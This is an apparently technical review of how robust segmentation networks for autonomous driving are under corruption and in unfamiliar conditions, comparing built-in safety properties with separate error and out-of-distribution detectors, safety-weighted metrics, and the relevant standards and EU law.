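| Network | Representation | Clean | Snow | Motion blur | Missing beams | Crosstalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaffleIron | Points | 76.1 / 65.8 | 49.6 / 49.3 | 59.5 / 33.0 | 65.2 / 59.3 | 33.1 / 22.5 |
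| FRNet | Projection | 75.1 / 66.0 | 66.5 / 49.5 | 39.9 / 54.9 | 67.7 / 57.3 | 65.8 / 43.9 |
| MinkowskiNet | Voxels | 73.5 / 64.3 | 40.4 / 53.3 | 73.4 / 32.9 | 68.5 / 56.3 | 26.6 / 58.3 |
| HARP-NeXt | Combined | 77.1 / 65.1 | 65.6 / 46.0 | 34.9 / 43.2 | 67.8 / 57.0 | 67.3 / 43.8 |

All four networks perform fairly well with missing beams, but false points from crosstalk cut WaffleIron's score by more than half on both datasets. The two corruptions may not be comparable in severity, so this only weakly suggests that wrong data does more harm than missing data.

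On nuScenes, MinkowskiNet is almost immune to motion blur but fails under crosstalk, while HARP-NeXt shows the opposite pattern. Abou Haidar and colleagues attribute MinkowskiNet's strength to the way voxels pool neighbouring points. But on SemanticKITTI the order reverses for both corruptions, so the voxel representation alone cannot explain the results. They point out that SemanticKITTI's sensor produces denser scans, which encourage networks to rely on fine geometric detail. An engineer therefore needs to test a network family on the intended sensor before choosing it for robustness.

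Average scores also obscured a serious weakness in segmenting people. FRNet has the best clean mIoU on SemanticKITTI, but after the classes were merged into seven groups, its IoU for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists was 55.6%, compared with 83.5% for MinkowskiNet.

Moving to another city lowered scores more than most of the corruptions did. On scans from Paris, some of them recorded in rain, the best network trained on nuScenes scored 32.5%, although both datasets use the same lidar model. For networks trained on SemanticKITTI, the sensor was different too, and MinkowskiNet scored 33.3% but FRNet only 3.4%. Lidar can supply distances that a camera lacks, but labels predicted from it are no more reliable in unfamiliar conditions than those predicted from camera images.

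Speed is another obstacle, because none of the networks in the robustness tests could keep up with the sensors on an embedded computer. The fastest processed 14.1 scans per second on nuScenes, where the sensor produces 20, and 9.2 on SemanticKITTI, where it produces 10.

### Stabilising labels with earlier frames

A car's camera also provides more evidence over time. Raindrops and noise change from frame to frame while the road stays in place, so recent frames can reveal what a corrupted one hides. Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Video Models*, add small adapters to a network trained on single images. The original weights stay fixed, and each adapter mixes a feature's current value z(t) with its previous stabilised value:

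s(t) = β · z(t) + (1 − β) · s(t − 1)

With β = 1 the past has no influence, and with β = 0 the old value never changes. A fixed β would blur moving objects, so a small controller network compares the current and previous frames and features to predict a separate β for every value. A more elaborate version can also take old values from neighbouring positions, which lets features follow a moving object over a short distance.

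Training minimises the error plus λ times the change between successive predictions. If λ is below ½ and the distance measure is a norm, the correct sequence still has the lowest loss, even when the scene changes. If λ exceeds the number of frames minus one, repeating the first prediction for every frame becomes optimal. Dutson and colleagues confirmed this collapse in experiments on image enhancement and denoising.

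The segmentation experiments used DeepLabv3+ with a lightweight MobileNet encoder and video from the game GTA V. Instability is the share of pixels whose label changes from one frame to the next. Each cell shows the percentage without adapters, then with them.

| Input | mIoU | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40.6 → 41.1 | 7.9 → 5.9 |
| 10% of image patches blacked out | 6.0 → 40.5 | 45.4 → 6.4 |
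| 10% of frames blacked out | 36.9 → 40.6 | 20.9 → 6.3 |
| Elastic distortion | 37.7 → 40.3 | 9.0 → 6.4 |
| Strong JPEG compression | 10.9 → 33.7 | 21.6 → 6.6 |
| Impulse noise | 5.1 → 39.9 | 31.2 → 6.5 |

The adapters restored almost all the lost accuracy in every case except JPEG compression. But the comparison favours them, because they were trained on the corruption used in the test, while the original network was trained on clean images. A parallel experiment on removing noise from rainy video suggests how much this matters. Adapters raised image quality from 21.4 to 28.6 decibels, but Dutson and colleagues reached 32.2 by retraining the network on rain without adapters. Using both gave 32.6 and steadier video. The table doesn't include a retrained DeepLabv3+, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from earlier frames.

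A car will also encounter corruptions that its developers did not train for, or several at once. Dutson and colleagues combined adapters that had each been trained for a single corruption, again testing them on denoising. This worked in most cases, but less well when the second corruption made the first harder to recognize, as when compression smeared impulse noise.

### Delay in recognising a sudden obstacle

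Smoothing over time can delay recognising a new object. Suppose a feature has to exceed 0.5 before the network labels a pedestrian, and its raw value jumps from 0 to 1 when the person steps out from behind a van. With a fixed β of 0.2, the stabilised values are 0.20, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59, so the network doesn't label the pedestrian until the fourth frame. At ten frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 4 metres in the extra 0.3 seconds.

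The controller can avoid this delay by raising β wherever the image really has changed. But an adapter trained on blacked-out patches has learned that sudden local changes are often faults to suppress, so it may also suppress the change caused by a pedestrian stepping out.

The training loss also favours waiting. Consider a three-frame example with λ = 0.4, where the network predicts 0 for road and 1 for obstacle and the distance is the absolute difference. If the truth is 0, 1, 1 and the network predicts 0, 0, 1, its loss is 1.0 higher than for the correct sequence. If the truth is 0, 0, 0 and it predicts 0, 1, 0, its loss is 1.8 higher. Training therefore penalises a one-frame false alarm almost twice as heavily as recognising an obstacle one frame late. The segmentation adapters used the same λ but measured distance with cross-entropy, for which the guarantee about correct sequences doesn't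 hold.

Dutson and colleagues did not measure this delay for segmentation. They report mIoU, pixel accuracy and instability, and a brief delay would barely affect any of them. Their test sequences average about 1,060 frames, so recognising a pedestrian three frames late affects about 0.3% of the frames in a sequence, and only a few pixels in each. Late recognition could even lower instability. A direct test would count the frames between an object's first appearance and its first correct label, with and without the adapters, and report the longest delays as well as the average.

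## Separate detectors and the case for each approach

Depth training, extra sensors and temporal smoothing change the labels that a segmentation network produces. A separate detector leaves the labels unchanged and flags regions where they are probably wrong, or whole images that are unlike the training data. Some detectors are small additions that use the network's own scores, while others are complete models that don't use its output. A detector that relies more on the network is more likely to fail where the network does, such as on the same pedestrian.

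### Predicting wrong labels

On a labelled image, developers can map the pixels where a segmentation network's label differs from the human one. In *FSNet*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to predict these error maps. One of its encoders receives the photograph and a condensed version of the class scores. Another receives the predicted label map, the highest softmax probability and the entropy. A decoder combines their features with those of the segmentation encoder and estimates how likely each pixel's label is to be wrong. The two networks train together, but only after the segmentation network has converged on its own.

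The table shows how well, in per cent, three methods found the errors of an FCN trained on Cityscapes. SynthCP also uses a second network, which compares the photograph with an image generated from the label map.

| Method | Average precision, Cityscapes | AUROC, Cityscapes | Average precision, BDD100K | AUROC, BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 50.3 | 91.5 | 60.4 | 75.0 |
| SynthCP | 55.5 | 92.9 | 62.8 | 76.6 |
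| FSNet | 67.8 | 94.4 | 72.3 | 83.2 |

FSNet performs best throughout, but all three methods detect errors less well on the unfamiliar roads of BDD100K, where detection matters most. Their AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common errors are, was lower there than on Cityscapes. Rahman and colleagues conclude that FSNet detects errors better on BDD100K, but this is misleading because average precision rises when errors become more common, and the FCN's mIoU fell from 29.9% on Cityscapes to 19.6% on BDD100K.

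A detector can also reject labels. Coverage is the share of pixels whose labels it accepts, and risk is the error rate among those pixels. At 60% coverage on Cityscapes, the risk was 10.5% with FSNet and 15% to 17.5% with the other methods. The FCN was a very weak network, and a modern network's errors may be harder to predict.

FSNet depends heavily on the network it checks. Its average precision on Cityscapes fell from 67.8% to 45.9% without the label map, and to 52.8% without the segmentation encoder's features. Removing the input image lowered it only to 60.0%. If the encoder represents a grey sofa as road, the detector receives the same misleading features. Rahman and colleagues trained both networks on the same images, which gives the detector more examples than the usual method of reserving about a fifth of the data for it. But a segmentation network makes fewer mistakes on images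 it was trained on, so the errors the detector learns from may not resemble those made while driving.

### Rebuilding the image

In *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) turned the label map back into a picture. If the network labels a lost tyre as road, the image generator paints road in its place and the tyre disappears. Subtracting the two pictures would not single out the tyre, because a label map shows where a car is but not its colour, so ordinary cars would differ too. A third network therefore receives the photograph, the generated picture and the label map, and marks the differences that suggest a mislabelled object.

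Training this network requires no unknown objects. Lis and colleagues took correct label maps from Cityscapes, gave random objects the wrong class and generated pictures from the altered maps. The network learned to find the altered objects.

In tests on small items left on the street and on 60 photographs of animals, rocks and other hazards, the method beat dropout, an ensemble of four PSPNets and an autoencoder trained on road texture. It also raised false alarms on known things that looked unusual, such as a fence and a dark sky, which Lis and colleagues acknowledge would be a distraction in real driving. The method missed some animals that the network had labelled as people, and hay labelled as vegetation. Mistaking an animal for a person is less dangerous than mistaking it for road, because the car still has an obstacle in its map.

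Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, rebuilt the photograph from the encoder's features instead. They froze a trained DeepLabv3+ and added a second decoder that learned to reproduce the input image. It should do this well for familiar scenes and badly for unfamiliar ones. The peak signal-to-noise ratio measures the quality:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

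where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1. At 20 decibels, a typical colour value is off by 10% of the scale, and at 13 decibels by 22%.

The training images were computer-generated scenes at dawn. New dawn scenes mostly scored between 18 and 22 decibels, and scenes with other light, weather or seasons between 13 and 20. Because the ranges overlap, one image was often not enough to tell the dawn scenes from the others. Averaging over 50 images separated them completely, but at five images a second this takes ten seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 140 metres. Sämann and Gross expect a faster camera to shorten the delay, but it may help less than they hope, because frames taken closer together are more alike and their errors average out less.

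Reconstruction quality was also a poor indicator of whether the labels were right. Among the unfamiliar scenes, mIoU fell slightly as the reconstruction improved. The detector can detect when a car has left the conditions covered by training, but its segmentation network may still label those conditions well.

### Distance from the training data

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, rejected individual pixels by their Mahalanobis distance. For each class c, they collected the network's output vectors o at correctly labelled training pixels and computed the mean μ(c) and covariance S(c). For a new pixel with predicted class c, the distance is

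d = √( (o − μ(c))ᵀ · S(c)⁻¹ · (o − μ(c)) )

The method rejects the label if d exceeds a threshold. It uses only the network's output, so d is a post-hoc score rather than a separate detector, but the same rejection scheme would work with either.

Henriksson and colleagues defined risk as 1 − IoU and set an example requirement of at most 15% risk with at least 50% coverage. The table shows mIoU before rejection and the coverage remaining at 15% risk, both in per cent. Both networks were trained only on Cityscapes.

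| Test images | DeepLabv3+ mIoU | DeepLabv3+ coverage | PSPNet mIoU | PSPNet coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 81.0 | 98.7 | 82.5 | 99.2 |
| KITTI-360 validation (Germany) | 74.7 | 93.5 | 72.8 | 86.2 |
| A2D2 (Germany) | 68.8 | 42.7 | 59.4 | 0.3 |
| BDD100K (USA) | 57.5 | 0.6 | 46.9 | 0.1 |

On Cityscapes, rejecting 1.3% of pixels was enough to reduce DeepLabv3+'s risk from 19% to 15%. On American roads, the method would have had to reject nearly every pixel, and keeping half of them would have meant a risk of 28.6%. On several datasets, a stricter threshold raised PSPNet's risk because the method discarded correct labels faster than wrong ones.

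These results are optimistic because Henriksson and colleagues spread 60 thresholds between the smallest and largest distance in each image, which they say is not feasible while driving. Differences in cameras and labelling rules also contributed to the poor scores on A2D2 and BDD100K.

Coverage measured in pixels can hide what the method has rejected. In a Cityscapes image, 1.3% of the pixels can contain 27 distant pedestrians, each 20 by 50 pixels. Developers should therefore report coverage for each class and count how many people lose their labels.

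### Detecting attacks

Attacks often change the network's confidence in detectable ways. Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, summarised each image in 22 numbers: the average probability of each of the 19 classes and three averages that measure uncertainty. Simple classifiers then used these numbers to judge whether someone had altered the image. Some classifiers learned only from clean images, and others also learned from examples of one weak attack. The researchers tested the classifiers against a range of other attacks on five networks.

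The average accuracy was 89.4% with the best threshold for each case. If the detector is wrong equally often on clean and attacked images, it flags about 11% of clean ones. At ten frames a second, that is about one false alarm every second, even though almost no car will ever be attacked.

The detector worked worst when an attack left the network confident in its wrong labels. It was also less accurate on the transformers SETR and SegFormer, whose labels the attacks changed less. On DeepLabv3+, it did better than one might expect against attacks that erased a single class, such as pedestrians, with an AUROC of 80% to 100%. All these results assume, as Maag and colleagues state, that the attacker doesn't know the detector. Arnab and colleagues' tests of JPEG compression show how much protection can disappear when that assumption fails.

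Lis and colleagues also used their generated pictures to detect attacks and reached an AUROC of 90% to 100%. But those attacks replaced the labels across the whole image, which makes the generated picture look nothing like the photograph. An attack that erased one distant pedestrian would change the generated picture very little.

### Foundation models as detectors

A detector can also work without the segmentation network. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) uses two pretrained models without further training: SAM 2, which outlines whatever region a user points to, and Depth Anything V2, which estimates depth from a single photograph.

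The method points SAM 2 at the road with three fixed points near the bottom of the image. Two points near the top mark what is not road, and a box limits the search to the lower 70%. SAM 2 returns a score ℓ for each pixel, which is high where it is confident that the pixel belongs to the road. The anomaly score is

s = 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−ℓ))

A box on the road therefore appears as a hole in the road region. Manhole covers and painted markings can cause holes too, so the method compares each suspicious region with a ring of road around it:

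Δ = |median depth of the region − median depth of the ring|

It discards the region if Δ is below 0.001 on a depth scale from 0 to 1. It also discards regions smaller than 200 pixels, which removes specks of noise but would remove a distant box of 14 by 14 pixels too.

Each cell below gives average precision, then FPR95, both in per cent. PGN is a post-hoc score that uses the segmentation network's gradients.

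| Method | LostAndFound | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 30.1 / 33.2 | 15.7 / 16.6 | 28.0 / 72.1 |
| PGN | 69.3 / 9.8 | 16.5 / 19.7 | 36.7 / 61.4 |
| Road mask with depth | 71.5 / 3.2 | 51.3 / 3.8 | 14.6 / 69.7 |

Varghese and colleagues designed their method only for obstacles on the road. It does well on those and badly on RoadAnomaly, where obstacles can be anywhere. But the comparison includes only methods that need no training on unknown objects and no extra models. It leaves out RbA, which has a far higher average precision on the same obstacle images, even without outlier training.

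The depth check affects only the score for whole objects. On the Street Obstacle Sequences videos, it raised the mean F1 from 23.0% to 33.7%, but on LostAndFound only from 48.9% to 49.6%. It can also remove real hazards that lie flat, such as a sheet of metal. The fixed points are another weakness. If an obstacle directly in front of the car covers one of them, SAM 2 would receive the obstacle as an example of road.

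A detector built on a foundation model can still perform poorly. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models*, Nayal, Salloum and colleagues (2025) grouped the features of a large InternImage network into five clusters and flagged clusters in which many pixels had low scores for every class. On the 60 photographs collected by Lis and colleagues, their method had an average precision of 50.0% and an FPR95 of 61.6%. SynthCP, which uses generated images, had an average precision of only 24.9% on the same photographs.

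In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) took an approach between a separate model and a built-in property. They froze a segmentation network with a DINOv2 encoder and trained a copy of its last block to outline anomalies. Because pasted animals may teach a detector to look for strange textures, they also moved ordinary background objects from Cityscapes onto the road. A traffic cone moved from the roadside into the lane becomes dangerous, although its texture stays the same.

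The branch reached an average precision of 96.6% on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track, with an FPR95 of 2.5%. It was weaker on the small real hazards of Fishyscapes, with 77.8% against 93.6% for PixOOD. The branch is also limited in what it can find, because its queries use only regions where the original network gives its best class a probability below 0.9. If the network labels a sofa as road with a probability of 0.95, the queries can't use that region directly.

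| Detector | Input from the segmentation network | Other input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSNet | Scores, labels and features | Photograph | Error probability per pixel |
| Generated picture | Label map | Photograph | Map of mismatches |
| Second decoder | Encoder features | Photograph, for comparison | One quality score per image |
| Mahalanobis rejection | Class scores | None | Accepted and rejected pixels |
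| Attack detection | Class probabilities | None | Attack probability per image |
| Road mask with depth | None | Photograph | Obstacles on the road |
| LARAD | Features and class probabilities | None | Outlines of anomalies |

### Errors that pass unnoticed

What matters for safety is how often the network fails and the detector misses the failure:

P(unnoticed) = P(network errs) · P(detector misses, given that the network errs)

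If the network mislabels 2% of hazards and the detector misses 30% of those errors, 0.6% of hazards pass unnoticed. False alarms are also a problem. If the detector raises one on 1% of frames, then at ten frames a second it raises one every ten seconds on average, or 360 an hour.

Engineers have to measure the second factor in the formula, the detector's miss rate, on the network's own failures, because a small, grey, half-hidden object is hard for both models. Suppose a test contains 10,000 hazards, of which the network mislabels 200 (2%) and the detector misses 500 (5%). Multiplying the two rates suggests that both models miss ten hazards, or 0.1%. But if 60 of the detector's misses fall among the network's 200 errors, the true figure is 0.6%.

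Measuring how often the detector misses the network's failures takes a lot of data. If the network gets 2% of hazards wrong, a test with 1,000 hazards would give only about 20 failures. If the detector missed six of them, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would run from about 15% to 52%. With 60 misses among 200 failures, it would run from about 24% to 37%. For comparison, the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan has 31 distinct obstacles. Retraining the network also changes which hazards it gets wrong, so engineers would have to measure again.

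In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin and colleagues make the related argument that a monitor exists to catch wrong predictions, but researchers often test whether it can recognise data from outside the training distribution. In their image classification experiments, a very good score on that test could give a false impression of safety, and the test did not reliably identify the monitor that caught the most errors. Segmentation has the same problem, because a detector can score well by flagging a snowy street that the network labels correctly, while missing an ordinary pedestrian labelled as road on a sunny day.

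### Weighting errors by danger

Even the share of unnoticed hazards treats a bin on the pavement like a child in front of the car. A safety-weighted version gives each hazard i a weight w(i):

U = Σ w(i) · u(i) / Σ w(i), summed over all hazards i

where u(i) is 1 if the network mislabels the hazard and the detector misses the error, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a test has ten hazards in the car's path, with a weight of 10 each, and 90 elsewhere, with a weight of 1. One system overlooks two hazards, both in the path, so U is 20/190, or 10.5%. Another overlooks five, all elsewhere, and scores 5/190, or 2.6%. Without weights, the first system would look better, with 2% against 5%.

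Cheng, Knoll and Liao's ranking of wrong pixels reflects the same concern. Weights can also account for the speed of the car, the time left to brake and how easily a person could be hurt. Choosing any of these weights involves judgement, and in the example the ranking changes once the weight exceeds 2.5. Developers should therefore fix the weights before they see the results, and publish the unweighted counts as well.

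False alarms need their own weights because their consequences vary. Slowing slightly for a shadow is a nuisance, but braking hard for one on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision.

### From warning to driving decision

Henriksson and colleagues point out that rejecting a label does not remove the danger, because the car still has to respond to the part of the scene it can't identify. Sämann and Gross suggest switching to a redundant system with different sensors or training data, or entering an emergency mode that ends the drive as soon as possible. An image-level warning can support such a decision, but it doesn't give a planner the location of an object it has to steer around.

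Planners can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flagged frames in a row before responding. Requiring three would almost eliminate alarms that occurred independently in 1% of frames. However, a shadow that looks like an obstacle in one frame usually does so in the next. Waiting also delays the response by 0.2 seconds at ten frames a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2.8 metres.

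Instead of issuing a yes-or-no warning, the perception system can pass its uncertainty to the planner. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, convert several camera images into a map of the scene from above. For every class at every position, their network predicts a mean score and a standard deviation. It draws several random scores from this distribution, applies softmax to each set and averages the results. Adding up the classes on which a car may drive gives p, the probability that the position is drivable. The safety score is

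S = p · (1 − H) + 0.5 · H

where H is the entropy of the choice between drivable and not drivable, measured in bits. It is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and 1 when p is 0.5. A position with a p of 0.95 gets a score of 0.82, and one with a p of 0.7 gets 0.52, close to the neutral value of 0.5.

The planner proposes several paths and gives each the lowest safety score along its length. It is more likely to choose paths with higher scores, and it discards any that cross ground labelled as not drivable. Ryu and colleagues report the best results to date on the NAVSIM driving benchmark, with substantial gains in its hardest scenes. In that benchmark, other road users do not react to the car.

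The formula itself adds less than it appears to. It can be rewritten as

S − 0.5 = (p − 0.5) · (1 − H)

Because H depends only on p, a higher p always gives a higher safety score S. Ranking paths by their lowest S therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their lowest p, although the planner's preference between paths may be stronger or weaker. Any real information about uncertainty must enter earlier, when the network averages its random scores. The standard deviation captures noise and ambiguity like that seen in training, so a sofa that the network confidently labels as road still gets a high safety score.

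Avoiding uncertain areas can also create a new hazard, because a planner that does so tends to leave its lane to get around them. Partly for this reason, Ryu and colleagues added a training loss that keeps the car near the centre of its lane.

### The case for building safety in

Built-in properties can prevent an error, whereas most detectors can only report one. If a stronger encoder labels a pedestrian in fog correctly, the car doesn't need a fallback. Varshney's 2016 paper *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* draws on a similar preference for prevention in safety engineering. Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when builders avoid using hydrogen in an airship. Safe fail, another strategy in the paper, keeps a system safe when it fails, for example by having it decline to give an answer.

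Critics can reply that no segmentation network is inherently safe in this sense. Pretraining makes errors in fog less common but does not rule them out. Certificates come closest because they rule out some label changes, but only for tiny changes to the image. A built-in property also does not protect against kinds of failure that its designers did not consider. These limits weaken the argument for inherently safe design, but preventing most errors is still better than handling all of them afterwards.

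Building detection into the segmentation network also saves computation. A Dirichlet output layer reuses what the network has already computed, while the method of Varghese and colleagues runs two more large models. Mu and colleagues argue that chains of large models are too slow for a car. But some built-in methods also need extra computation. Hammam's variational layer, for example, runs the decoder repeatedly. A separate detector could save computation by running on a smaller image or on every third frame, but it would then miss small objects or react later.

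A single network also leaves developers with only one model to validate. This helps less if the new property affects ordinary labels, because developers must then retest the whole network after every adjustment. For example, Brosch and colleagues' evidential training made DeepLabv3+ much less accurate on known classes. Developers can retune a separate detector without risking the accuracy of the label map.

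### The case for adding a detector

The main argument for a separate detector is independence, since a model trained differently for a different task may detect what the network misses. But most of the detectors above depend on the network's scores or features. The road mask is the clearest exception, but it uses the same photograph, so glare can cause both to fail. As with redundant networks, even a modest correlation between failures removes much of the benefit. A detector that used lidar would be more independent, though fog and spray can affect lidar as well.

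A separate detector also lets a developer leave the network unchanged. A carmaker that buys its perception software may be unable to retrain it, and a hospital may not want to change a system that has already passed its tests. Either can still benefit from newer research by replacing only the detector. This works best for detectors that take nothing from the network. If the network changed, engineers would have to retrain FSNet and recompute Henriksson and colleagues' class averages.

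A detector can be easier to test than the segmentation network because its task can be simpler. A detector that finds anything sticking up from the road doesn't need a list of 19 classes, and engineers can test it on photographs of boxes, tyres and animals without running the network. These tests can reveal a bad detector, but showing that the combined system is safe requires testing both models together, because safety depends on how often the detector misses the network's errors.

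False alarms are the most practical objection to adding a detector. Drivers will switch off a detector that stops the car every few minutes, but if developers raise its threshold to prevent this, it will miss more hazards. Drivers can tolerate more false alarms if the car responds more gently, such as by slowing down. Uncertainty estimates built into the segmentation network have the same problem, because the car also needs a threshold for acting on them.

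### What standards and law require

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a flipped bit in memory. Developers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation occurs and how well people can control it. More serious ratings bring stricter requirements. Developers may divide a requirement between redundant components, each with a lower rating, if they can show that the components are sufficiently independent. This gives them a reason to add a detector, but it would be hard to show sufficient independence for one that shares the network's encoder. According to Henriksson and colleagues, earlier research found that most of the standard's methods did not suit neural networks.

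A network can label a sofa as road without malfunctioning. ISO 21448 covers such cases, where a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. It requires developers to look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, reduce the risk and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can reduce the risk by improving the network, adding a monitor or restricting where the car may drive. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements specific to the AI system, suitable data and an argument, backed by evidence, that the system meets those requirements. Measures inside the model and in the surrounding system can both contribute.

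Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. It lists technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to cause errors. In the text adopted in 2024, the article does not apply directly to cars and trains, which have their own approval laws, but future rules under those laws must take it into account.

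None of the four prescribes a built-in property or a separate detector. They leave the choice to developers, who must justify it with evidence about the complete system.
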